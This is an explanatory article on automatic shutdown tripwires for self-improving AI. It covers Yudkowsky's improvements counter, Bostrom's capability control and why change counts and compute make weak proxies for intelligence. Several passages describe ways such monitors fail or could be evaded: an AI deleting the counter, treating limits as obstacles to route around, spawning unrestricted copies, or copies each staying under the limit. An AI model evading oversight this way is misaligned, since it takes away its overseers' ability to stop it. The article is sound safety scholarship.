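# Automatic shutdown triggers for self-improving AI and the problem of measuring gains in intelligence

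## What is a capability tripwire for a self-improving AI?

A capability tripwire is a mechanism that automatically slows, pauses or shuts down an artificial intelligence (AI) system when a measure of its ability crosses a set limit. People who propose tripwires mostly have in mind self-improving AI, a system that changes its own code, training or methods, or builds its successor, so that later versions are more capable. They worry that such a system could improve faster than its operators can follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an early version in 2001, an "improvements counter" that reacts when a program changes itself too often or too fast. The switch is easy to build, at least for a system that does not resist it, but deciding what should trip it is hard because there is no agreed measure of intelligence and the most important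 gains may be ones that nobody thought to test for.

### The intelligence explosion

A program that tunes its own settings once and then gets no further has improved itself. In recursive self-improvement, each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion". He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later authors usually date to 1965. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the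 last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before, and how long each step would take. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) approaches these questions through an analogy with a nuclear pile. The reaction in a pile depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky asks what k might be for a machine that uses its intelligence to improve itself, and sketches three cases.

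If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose w units of thinking produce an improvement of only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908. Adding that gain to w and trying again yields log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds add next to nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and people have some chance to react. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the machine rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. This third case is a hard takeoff, a rise from modest to far-above-human ability that is too fast for people to respond while it happens. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines a recent version of the idea, in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through better algorithms and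 training methods on existing chips.

The pile also shows why the speed of growth matters when designing a safeguard. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons (0.6%) emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, Yudkowsky notes, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fourteen doublings would then have taken about a second and a half, too little time for anyone to push the rod back in. Yudkowsky's point is that Fermi understood his material well enough to predict what the pile would do, and that nobody understands thinking that well. He does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

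### Hanson's doubt

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a hard takeoff in one machine is very unlikely. He began debating this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and their exchange is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is their word for such a sudden rise). His main evidence is economic research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements by many people, and that single insights with very wide use are rare. He counts only three times in the last few million years when overall growth sped up suddenly and stayed faster: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The gains spread more evenly each time because knowledge had become easier to copy. Hanson estimates that Western Europe, which started the Industrial Revolution, increased its relative number of descendants by less than a factor of 2.5.

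Hanson's favourite test case is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built tools for building better tools, which is close to a plan for recursive self-improvement. The team was years ahead of its time, but it had not become radically more productive when it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asks why a small AI project should do any better.

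Yudkowsky answers that the effect of an improvement depends on how much of the work it applies to. If a team makes a tool 50% better but the tool accounts for only 5% of the team's performance, the team gets 2.5% better, which is probably too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25%, and the team is much more likely to find the next improvement. Engelbart could speed up typing and editing, but he could not improve the brains that did the thinking. An AI that improves its own thinking is working on the larger share of its performance. This answers the Engelbart example well but is weaker against Hanson's wider point, since an AI might still need thousands of small insights that rivals also find or copy.

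According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from near-powerlessness to overwhelming power, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. Developers now train their systems on data instead of coding them by hand, so the figures are more useful as a measure of the two men's disagreement than as forecasts for present systems. Hanson has kept to his view. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) objects that the feared event requires many things to happen together. The AI would need a method of self-improvement that is far faster than any before it and works across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. The AI would also have to become an agent, and its goals would have to change radically along the way.

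This dispute affects whether a tripwire is worth having. If Hanson is right, growth will come from many firms at once, no single machine will show a dramatic jump, and people will have time to respond without an automatic device. Growth could still be fast, since Yudkowsky cites a prediction by Hanson that AI could cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year. Hanson also told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that now is probably not the right time to work on AI risk. If Yudkowsky is right, the growth to watch for is in a single machine, and the monitoring has to be automatic. A milder case for monitoring growth doesn't depend on a single machine taking over. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated AI research could bring catastrophic capabilities sooner, so that governments fail to recognise new threats.

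### Tripwires among the methods of control

The best-known account of tripwires is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the ways of controlling a highly capable AI into motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Capability control has four forms. Boxing confines the system to a few approved channels to the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it has reason to cooperate. Stunting restricts its hardware, cognitive abilities or information. Tripwires, the fourth form, run diagnostic tests on the system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they find signs of dangerous activity.

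Bostrom places tripwires closest to stunting, since both serve mainly as temporary protection during development. Unlike an incentive, a tripwire works even if the AI doesn't know the consequences of its actions. He doubts that any tripwire could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around it, but he considers tripwires an important extra safeguard before that stage. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on Bostrom's book, writes in *Superintelligence 13* that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence while some less careful project catches up.

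Bostrom's tripwires monitor an AI's behaviour, content or ability. Behaviour tripwires include detectors around a boxed AI that pick up attempts at radio communication, and a fake internet connection (an "Ethernet port of Eden") that leads to an off switch. Content tripwires detect events such as a change in how the AI represents its final values, or its first intention to deceive. Ability tripwires use frequent automated tests, and slow or pause the AI if it improves unexpectedly fast or nears a level of competence that might be dangerous.

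Behaviour and content tripwires detect actual or intended misbehaviour. Many people use the word only in that sense. *Tripwire*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines a tripwire as a device that detects signs of misalignment, meaning goals that differ from the ones the system's makers intended. Unlike these, an ability tripwire detects growth in ability, so it requires a measure of intelligence. It should fire even on a well-behaved system if that system is growing too fast, because its makers can no longer be sure that recent checks still apply. It could also miss a treacherous system whose abilities stay level.

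People in AI policy now commonly use "tripwire" in a looser sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a list of "tripwire capabilities" for if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if its AI gains a certain ability. The author looked for abilities that, without such protections, carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe with more than $100 billion in damages. A tripwire in this sense is a threshold in a written policy. People decide whether a system has crossed it, and crossing it need not trigger an automatic shutdown.

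### The five parts of a tripwire

Any growth tripwire needs a record of some property of the system, a way to turn that record into a number, a threshold, an action to take when the number reaches the threshold, and a rule for restarting. The pressure relief valve on a steam boiler has all five.

| Part | Relief valve | Capability tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The push of the steam against a disc | Test results, changes to the code, computing power, or something else |
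| Number | Pressure, in bar | A score with no agreed unit |
| Threshold | A pressure safely below the one that bursts the boiler | A level of ability, or a rate of improvement |
| Action | The disc lifts and steam escapes | The system slows, pauses or shuts down |
| Restart rule | A spring closes the valve once the pressure has dropped a little | People investigate, then decide whether to go on |

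The first two rows are easy for the boiler engineer. A spring holds the disc over an opening, and the disc lifts when the steam pushes harder than the spring. That same steam would burst the boiler, so the valve responds to the danger itself. Pressure has a unit, and any two competent people with good gauges will agree on the reading. Engineers can also load test vessels until they burst, which tells them where to set the threshold.

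Intelligence can't be measured directly, only through how a system performs on tasks, so the result depends on which tasks somebody chose. A system may get much better at mathematics, slightly better at writing and no better at planning, and combining these into one score requires deciding how much each counts. Nobody can say that a score of 80 is safe and 90 is dangerous without knowing how the score relates to danger, and nobody can safely find out by letting a few AIs improve themselves out of control. Fermi, by contrast, could detect neutrons directly, and he used theory to predict that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium.

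The designer of a capability tripwire therefore has to use a proxy, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the ability of interest. The proxy can rise without any gain in the ability or, worse, hardly move while the ability surges.

These failures lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the tripwire fires although no dangerous growth is under way. Detection delay is the time, or the growth in ability, between the start of a surge and the tripwire firing. Reducing one usually makes the other worse. For example, a lower threshold catches a surge earlier but also stops more harmless progress.

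*When training AI we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, a proposal on LessWrong, would have developers test a model at ever shorter intervals once its training has used 10²² arithmetic operations, and stop training automatically if the scores show a jump or a kink. More frequent tests detect gains sooner. With weekly tests, ability that doubles every year rises by little more than 1% between tests, while ability that doubles every day rises 128-fold. But more tests also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, fifty independent tests of a smoothly improving model would produce at least one about 92% of the time. The proposal includes a statistical correction for this, but such corrections generally make each test less sensitive to a real jump.

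False alarms waste working time, but they do more harm by weakening the fifth part, the restart rule. In Bostrom's account, the programmers study the recordings after a shutdown, change the AI's code or its environment, and abandon the project if the problem is deep enough. He warns that a team in a hurry may just switch the system back on, or make a token change to keep the tripwire from triggering again, in which case the tripwire has made nobody safer even though it worked. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), expects that impatience to grow if tripwires repeatedly hold up a project. After many false alarms, a team is unlikely to investigate the next shutdown carefully.

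## How did the first designs work?

The improvements counter comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which Yudkowsky tries to work out how to build an AI that benefits people and keeps doing so after it rewrites itself. He worries that an AI could become capable of a hard takeoff before its programmers have finished working on its goals. He argues that a hard takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, and neither condition depends on the programmers' progress on its goals.

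His remedy is controlled ascent, a temporary slowing of self-improvement so that the programmers can catch up. He summarizes it as "Slow down and ask for directions." An advanced AI would itself have to want the delay, but in a primitive one the programmers can enforce it with the improvements counter, which is ordinary code.

### Eurisko

The primitive AI that Yudkowsky has in mind resembles Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, such as "look at extreme cases". It could also apply its heuristics to other heuristics to produce better ones, which made it an early and weak example of recursive self-improvement.

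Eurisko never had a hard takeoff, but it disturbs Yudkowsky that, as far as he knows, nobody ever thought of it as a risk. He compares it with the Manhattan Project, where people took seriously the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and three physicists still wrote a paper to show that it could not happen. Lenat switched Eurisko on with no safeguard except that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

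### Counting changes

Yudkowsky imagines a self-improving program designed like Eurisko. A first module adds one to a count whenever the program creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter, or makes a discovery. For an adjustment to count as successful, some test inside the program must already have rated it as a gain, so the count depends on the program's own scoring of its improvements.

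A second module compares the count with a limit. If the program makes about 1,000 improvements on an average day, the limit is 50,000 within 24 hours. When the count reaches the limit, the module pages the programmers, saves the system's state and shuts the system down. To detect this, the module can store the times of the latest 50,000 improvements. After each new improvement, it checks the oldest stored time and starts the shutdown procedure if that time was less than 24 hours ago.

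The threshold is fifty times the normal daily rate of changes, which is far outside the program's usual range. Yudkowsky doesn't derive it from any theory of how many changes make a program dangerous. Changes are easy to count, even though intelligence has no unit, but the count shows only that something unusual is happening. A sharp rise may be the start of a hard takeoff, or it may fade almost at once.

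He admits that a plain count would miss a takeoff that came from better improvements rather than more of them, or an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. Still, he thinks the simple version gives 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. He offers no calculation, so those percentages are best read as a figure of speech.

### Counting changes that nobody has reviewed

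A program making 49,000 improvements a day could make 686,000 in two weeks without setting off the 24-hour counter. Yudkowsky describes a more general version that would catch this. It has no time limit, counts only improvements that no programmer has validated, and fires when there are 50,000 of them.

A programmer validates by pressing a switch or typing a command, which might approve every improvement made up to half an hour ago. The half hour is unexplained, but presumably very recent changes haven't had time to show their effects. At 1,000 improvements a day, a team that validates before going home each evening should never set off the counter.

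The programmers can't read every change before validating, because even the normal rate of 1,000 improvements in an eight-hour working day is one every 29 seconds. In Yudkowsky's description, they watch the system and validate if they see no reason to slow it down. This version therefore measures how much the system has changed since a responsible person last looked at it. That is close to the purpose of controlled ascent, but its value depends on how carefully the person looked.

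The two versions differ most when growth is slow. Suppose there are 1,000 improvements on the first day, the daily number then doubles every day, and nobody validates any of them. The version that counts unvalidated improvements would fire about 14 hours into the sixth day, and the 24-hour version would fire a little less than a day later. If the rate instead rose slowly to 10,000 a day and stayed there, the version that counts unvalidated improvements would fire within days, but the 24-hour version would never fire.

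### An alert, a pause and a shutdown

Saving and shutting down is easy to program, but Yudkowsky considers it too extreme as a first response, and even slightly hostile towards the AI. He prefers to respond in steps. At 10,000 unvalidated improvements, the programmers get a small preliminary alert. At 50,000, the system keeps running but stops trying to improve itself. It saves and shuts down only if the count reaches 51,000.

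The gap of 1,000 allows for learning that continues automatically after the system has stopped looking for improvements. If the count rises through the whole gap, that suggests the pause has not worked. He would give AIs of intermediate maturity their own goals of pausing and shutting down, with a separate emergency shutdown at 51,050 in case they fail to act on them.

The pause also helps in everyday work when programmers need to make a set of coordinated changes, which is easier if the system isn't altering itself at the same time.

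The table shows when each step would come at three speeds. It assumes that nobody validates anything and that improvements continue at the same rate after the pause.

| Rate of improvement | Alert at 10,000 | Self-improvement off at 50,000 | Save and shut down at 51,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 10 days | 50 days | 51 days |
| 10,000 an hour | 1 hour | 5 hours | 5 hours 6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 an hour | 36 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes 4 seconds |

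Yudkowsky uses the slowest speed, which he expects on normal days, to show that the whole team could take a two-week holiday. In that time the system would make 14,000 unreviewed improvements. This is enough to trigger a preliminary alert on the tenth day, but far short of the 50,000 at which the system would stop improving itself until somebody had checked it. To reach that limit before the team came back, it would have to average about 3,600 improvements a day. He hopes that a programmer would answer the preliminary alert even on holiday.

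At 10,000 improvements an hour, the system is improving 240 times faster than normal, and either version of the counter would stop it after five hours if nobody stepped in. The 24-hour version would stop it even if the whole team were watching. With the other version, the team can keep the system running at full speed by validating repeatedly. If each press of the switch approves everything up to half an hour ago, 5,000 improvements remain on the count, and the team has to press it again within four and a half hours. A team working in shifts could keep this up for weeks. Yudkowsky presents this as an advantage, because people watching with interest can let a promising run continue. But the improvements would arrive at nearly three a second, and it is hard to see how the people at the switch would know what they were approving.

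The fastest case shows why Yudkowsky wants the program to check the count at every improvement. At a million improvements an hour, the system passes the limit in three minutes. If the program checked only once an hour, and the surge began just after a check, the next check would come 57 minutes too late, after another 950,000 improvements. Checking at every improvement takes very little processor time. Even at this rate, a 2 GHz processor, the speed Yudkowsky mentions, ticks about seven million times between improvements, and comparing two numbers takes a handful of ticks. People would be too slow to help, because they would have less than two and a half minutes between the alert and the limit.

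In these cases, the detection delay shrinks from fifty days to three minutes, but without validation it is always 50,000 changes to the system. The design therefore limits how different the system can become before somebody looks at it, provided that the number of changes is a fair guide to that difference.

### A makeshift worth having

Yudkowsky calls the counter "only a makeshift safeguard". It has blind spots, and he also worries that the AI might innocently remove it, mistaking it for a bug. The counter is code inside a system that rewrites its own code, and its purpose isn't represented in the system's goals.

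He thinks the low threshold will probably prevent this. Fifty normal days' worth of improvements should trigger the shutdown well before the system starts rewriting all of its source code. The next morning, the programmers could add an explanation of why a slower ascent is necessary before restarting it. This is plausible for a program like Eurisko, whose daily changes are mostly small, but less so for a system that can already make large changes to its own code on a normal day.

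He still wants a counter in every recursively self-improving system, including those whose makers aren't thinking about general intelligence. Building one is routine programming and doesn't require a breakthrough in AI research. It would also show that a project's developers had begun to think about safety. He claims only that a basic version of his goal system, together with a counter, would give an AI "a nonzero chance" of coming safely through a hard takeoff.

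His treatment of false alarms is more original. He expects almost every alert to be false but wants the alerts anyway, because he thinks a program's rapid improvement should happen while the team is present, even if it will soon level off. A system left running overnight should not change so much that its programmers can't recognise it the next day.

This partly answers the fear that repeated false alarms will make a team careless. People will keep reading alerts that regularly lead to something interesting. But the alerts have to be fairly rare, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often a healthy program would have a day fifty times busier than average. He made up the program and its numbers for the sake of discussion. A developer with a real system would have to watch it for some time before choosing a limit.

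### Slowing the AI down by other means

Other writers of the period also wanted to keep self-improvement slow, though mostly without a counter. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommend that the early stages of recursive self-improvement go slowly and with "rich human involvement". They call comparisons with nuclear chain reactions more poetic than scientific and say that unknown bottlenecks might hold the process back, but they still think the risk is worth reducing.

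Their method gives the AI a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs whenever it modifies itself. They point out that this is almost the opposite of boxing. They expect consultation to slow the AI down and make it less likely to develop in an unwanted direction. They don't name a rate of improvement at which anyone should stop the system.

Requiring the AI to consult could limit its speed even without a numerical threshold. If the AI had to ask a person about every change and each answer took a minute, it could make no more than 480 changes in an eight-hour day, about half as many as Yudkowsky's imaginary program makes on a normal day. The limit would disappear if other AGIs answered instead, because they could reply at machine speed. The limit also depends entirely on the AI's willingness to ask.

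Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) discuss this weakness in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling AGI. They warn that an AGI might treat a programmed restriction as another problem to solve in pursuing its goals. Even an AGI that wanted to keep its reluctance to improve quickly could get around it by building a copy of itself without that reluctance. They conclude that such limits could help control less sophisticated AGIs, which agrees with Yudkowsky's view that his counter is for primitive systems.

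Goertzel and Pitt also suggest letting AGIs monitor one another. In a community of roughly equal systems with similar ethics, the others could correct a member that started to misbehave. They concede that this would not protect against a member whose ethics changed during a hard takeoff, since it would soon be much more powerful than the rest. The others might still have a chance if the runaway system could not easily take over their resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy think such a community might be better able than humans to detect and stop an intelligence explosion. They add that "hard takeoff" is a relative term, because a still more sophisticated AGI could be too fast even for a network of very capable machines.

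A more drastic idea is the "AGI Nanny", an AGI of at least human intelligence that would have wide surveillance powers but would not seek to improve itself. It would forcibly stop any work that seemed likely to produce highly advanced AGI too early, and would give up control once people understood the subject well enough. It would act as a worldwide tripwire, triggered by the AGI's judgement instead of a count. Goertzel and Pitt see no reason in principle why it couldn't work, but they ask how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. They add that it might be no easier to build than the self-improving AGI it was meant to prevent.

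Goertzel and Pitt suggest a simpler way to keep the pace down, which is to start early. The same ideas about AGI lead to slower progress on today's computers and software tools than they would in ten or twenty years. Yudkowsky had similarly observed in 2001 that the longer AI takes to develop, the more computing power will be available when it arrives, and the faster a hard takeoff will go. He used this to argue for having safeguards ready, while Goertzel and Pitt use it to argue for building AGI sooner. Their advice assumes that early work doesn't itself bring better hardware and more money into the field.

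In an earlier essay, Goertzel (2002) had hoped to give AI values that would last through a takeoff. He criticised Yudkowsky's plan to make friendliness to humans an AI's highest goal, because he thought this goal was too specific and too unnatural for a non-human mind and would probably not survive repeated self-modification. He preferred to put more abstract values at the top. In his own system, Novamente, he built in a form of pleasure that rose when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of patterns and preserved old ones that had been useful to it. He thought the value of life and of other beings' happiness was too subtle to build in, so human teachers would have to instil it through experience. He admitted that nobody knew whether any of these values would survive, which left a need for some other way to stop the system if they didn't.

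The word "tripwire" was in use by 2011 for a device with a different trigger. In a document on GiveWell's site (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, says he would like to see more research on tripwires. His tripwires resemble the behaviour tripwires that Bostrom later described, and they stay hidden from the AGI. Hiding them might prevent what Yudkowsky feared would happen to his counter.

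### Who says what counts?

Several of these writers also faced the lack of an agreed measure of intelligence. Goertzel (2002) expected self-modification to raise intelligence exponentially, at least in theory, but wrote that nobody could estimate the exponent. Guesses about how long a takeoff would last ranged from minutes to years. In a footnote, he called comparisons of intelligence between species highly qualitative, and even IQ tests, which compare humans with one another, "crude and dubious".

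Ten years later, Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments were unlikely to ban AGI research, asking exactly how intelligent a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be for a ban to apply. About a dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop, largely to devise tests for progress towards AGI. They reached no definitive conclusions, and an earlier workshop with US Navy funding had been even less conclusive. The experts recommended a looser approach, in which people weigh up the results of several rigorous evaluations in different settings. A tripwire can't easily use this approach, because the weighing up requires people and takes time.

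The same gap appears in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. They describe a future of "capped intelligence", in which something prevents every AGI from exceeding a predetermined level, roughly that of humans, but they note that most accounts of an intelligence explosion don't define intelligence exactly. They also describe Grant Wilson's proposal for a treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". The experts wouldn't need a score, but a panel that has to meet and agree would be far too slow for a surge that takes minutes or hours.

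Yudkowsky's counter avoids the problem of defining intelligence by comparing a system's pace of improvement with its own past pace, but slow progress in the past may not predict slow progress later. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that when people and AIs develop new AI together, the human share of the work becomes the bottleneck. Halving that share at most doubles the speed, but cutting it from 50% to 1% could make development up to fifty times faster (they give ninety-nine, but the arithmetic supports fifty). A team that had seen only the first doubling would have little reason to expect a jump of that size, which would be just enough to take a program from 1,000 improvements a day to the counter's limit of 50,000.

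Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a more political objection to Yudkowsky's programme. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) examined the design recommendations of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He found that the guidelines set no rigorous standards for key terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions", and left the programmers or the AI to define them. He thought the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, which would define the terms to suit themselves.

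Hibbard therefore called for regulation, with a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. Yudkowsky had written that he expected any rules from Congress to be completely unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

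He doesn't discuss the improvements counter in his critique, but his objection applies well to it. The developer decides what counts as an improvement, what a normal day looks like and who may validate. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could stop counting adjusted parameters as improvements, or have someone press the validation switch every four hours.

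## Why do counts of changes and computing power give poor warning?

The improvements counter and limits on computing power both rely on quantities that are easy to record. But those quantities describe how a system was developed and don't measure what it can now do.

### Twenty changes or sixty thousand

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky writes that a sudden rise in either the number or the quality of improvements should trigger a slowdown, but the module he then describes counts only the number. He admits that it would miss a rise in quality, and that it would also miss a takeoff within the first 50,000 improvements.

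A limit on the number of changes can miss large gains and stop a program over small ones. Suppose a program finds 20 changes that each make it solve problems 1.5 times as fast, and the effects multiply. It becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, times as fast, so work that used to take a year now takes less than three hours. A limit of 50,000 changes would not stop it. Suppose another program adjusts its parameters 60,000 times in a day, and each adjustment makes it a millionth faster. Together the adjustments would make it only about 6% faster, but the limit would shut it down before it finished.

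A real experiment also ended with a count of 20. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent look for better ways to train a small language model. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, its training sped up by 11%, or about half a percent per change. The agent was improving another model, not itself, but the arithmetic is the same. Twenty changes can produce a gain of 11% or a gain of 3,325 times. The count would also have been 35 times higher if Karpathy had counted experiments instead of successes.

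The gains within one run can be just as uneven. The programmer Simon Willison describes on his weblog how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of Karpathy's system to speed up an ordinary program. The system made 93 changes in about 120 experiments. One of them cut the program's parsing time by about 12%, roughly as large an improvement as all 20 changes together made to Karpathy's program.

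The second blind spot remains even if later improvements are no larger than earlier ones. If each change makes a program 0.001% faster and the gains compound, 50,000 changes make it 1.65 times as fast. If each makes it 0.01% faster, they make it 148 times as fast. Yudkowsky based his limit on the number of changes in a normal day, which does not measure the size of each one, so the programmers could not know in advance whether the system would be slightly or vastly more capable by the time the counter reached the limit.

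### Weighting each change by its value

Weighting each change by how much it helps turns the count into a test of ability. Finding the weights requires testing the system before and after each change, and the weights then add up to the total rise in the test score. A weighted count therefore works only as well as the test does.

It also has to divide the credit among changes that affect one another. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of this, in which an AI consists of many parts, each either right or wrong, and solves a task only if every part the task needs is right. If a share p of the parts are right and each task needs k of them, the AI solves about pᵏ of the tasks.

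Suppose there are 20 parts and each task needs four. With ten parts right, the AI solves 0.5⁴ of the tasks, or about 6%. Correcting an eleventh part raises this to 9%, a gain of 3 percentage points. With 19 parts right it solves 81%, and correcting the last one adds nearly 19 points. The last correction is no cleverer than the earlier one, but a weighted counter would give it six times as much weight. A tripwire using these weights would register little during the first corrections and a great deal during the last few. The effect is more extreme on a single task. If three of its four parts are wrong, the AI can't solve it until all three are corrected, so the third correction is credited with the whole gain.

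Other gains involve no change to the program. Its operators might move it to chips ten times as fast or give it a better search tool, or it might start a thousand copies of itself. In each case its code could stay the same, so neither a plain count of changes nor a weighted one would rise. If each copy had its own counter, a thousand copies could also each make 49,999 changes in a day, or nearly 50 million in total, without setting off an alarm.

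### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Yudkowsky illustrated his counter with an invented program, but researchers have since built real programs that edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts as a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The model stays fixed while the program changes its harness, the software around the model, such as its tools, memory and prompts. The name comes from the "Gödel machine", computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version instead.

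The process keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round it picks one of them, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring. A second language model reads the record of a task that this version failed and proposes one improvement. The chosen version writes the improvement into its own code, and the resulting new version takes a coding test. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

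The main run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It produced 80 new versions, of which 41 could still edit code. The process discarded the other 39. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best new version solved 50.0%.

Eighty changes in two weeks is fewer than six a day. Yudkowsky's rule of fifty times the normal rate would put the limit at nearly 290 a day. This run could never reach that limit, because the process makes one new version per round regardless of its quality. The count would have risen at the same pace if the score had stayed at 20% or reached 100%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the process without the archive, so that each version had to build on the latest working one, the score reached only 23.0%.

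The gain in the main run came unevenly. Zhang and colleagues single out version 24 as a key innovation because many later advances descended from it. The changes behind the best version each look modest. For example, it can read a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and it tries again if its solution is empty or alters only the test files. The researchers do not estimate how much each change contributed to the 30-point gain, and there may be no correct way to divide it because the changes build on one another.

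The best version's line of descent also includes two steps, at rounds 4 and 56, where the score fell below the parent's. A counter weighted by immediate gains would have marked both as setbacks. Zhang and colleagues also tested a "greedy" variant that always builds on the highest scorer so far. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system, and 30.0% compared with 38.0% on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the 8-point gap there is probably not luck. If a version's current score were a good guide to its eventual value, always choosing the highest scorer should have worked at least as well.

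The effect of the same changes can also vary widely between models. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues ran other models in the original harness and in the best evolved one.

| Benchmark and model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
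| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. The improvements do carry over, but on Polyglot the gain shrinks from 16.5 points to 1.3. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model made no useful difference to the original harness's score but added 9.5 points to the evolved one's. That gain came from outside the program, which had not edited any of its own code, so a count of its changes would have missed it.

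### Changes that pay off late

Some of the same researchers later found a more striking case of delay. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure decides what kind of improvement to propose. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the program rewrite that procedure too. They first ran it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Then they tested the resulting programs on grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

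The programs scored 0.0 on the new subject at first. The researchers then froze the part that proposes changes and let it produce new versions for 50 rounds. The best of these typically scored 0.630, while a program without the earlier practice typically still scored 0.0 after 50 rounds. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes, since transferring only that part produced a gain of 0.620. The earlier runs had made the programs much better at producing improved programs, but a mathematics grading test at the start would have shown no gain.

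The advantage was largest when the researchers kept the proposing part fixed. When they let the programs rewrite it throughout a longer run of 200 rounds, those with earlier practice reached 0.640 and those without it 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the early gain also came from learning to give answers in the required format. The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, but their result does show that the value of a change may not be visible when the program makes it.

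One response is to judge a change by its descendants. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier system that decides which agent to modify next by pooling the test results of each agent and its descendants. *Hyperagents* used a related method to choose which programs to transfer, giving less credit to gains that came many generations later because those are harder to trace back to the original program. This is sensible for a search but too slow for a tripwire, which needs to act before the dangerous descendants exist.

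### The European threshold

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids some of these problems. Nobody has to decide what counts as an improvement, and more compute has usually meant a more capable model. Regulators have therefore used it as a proxy for ability.

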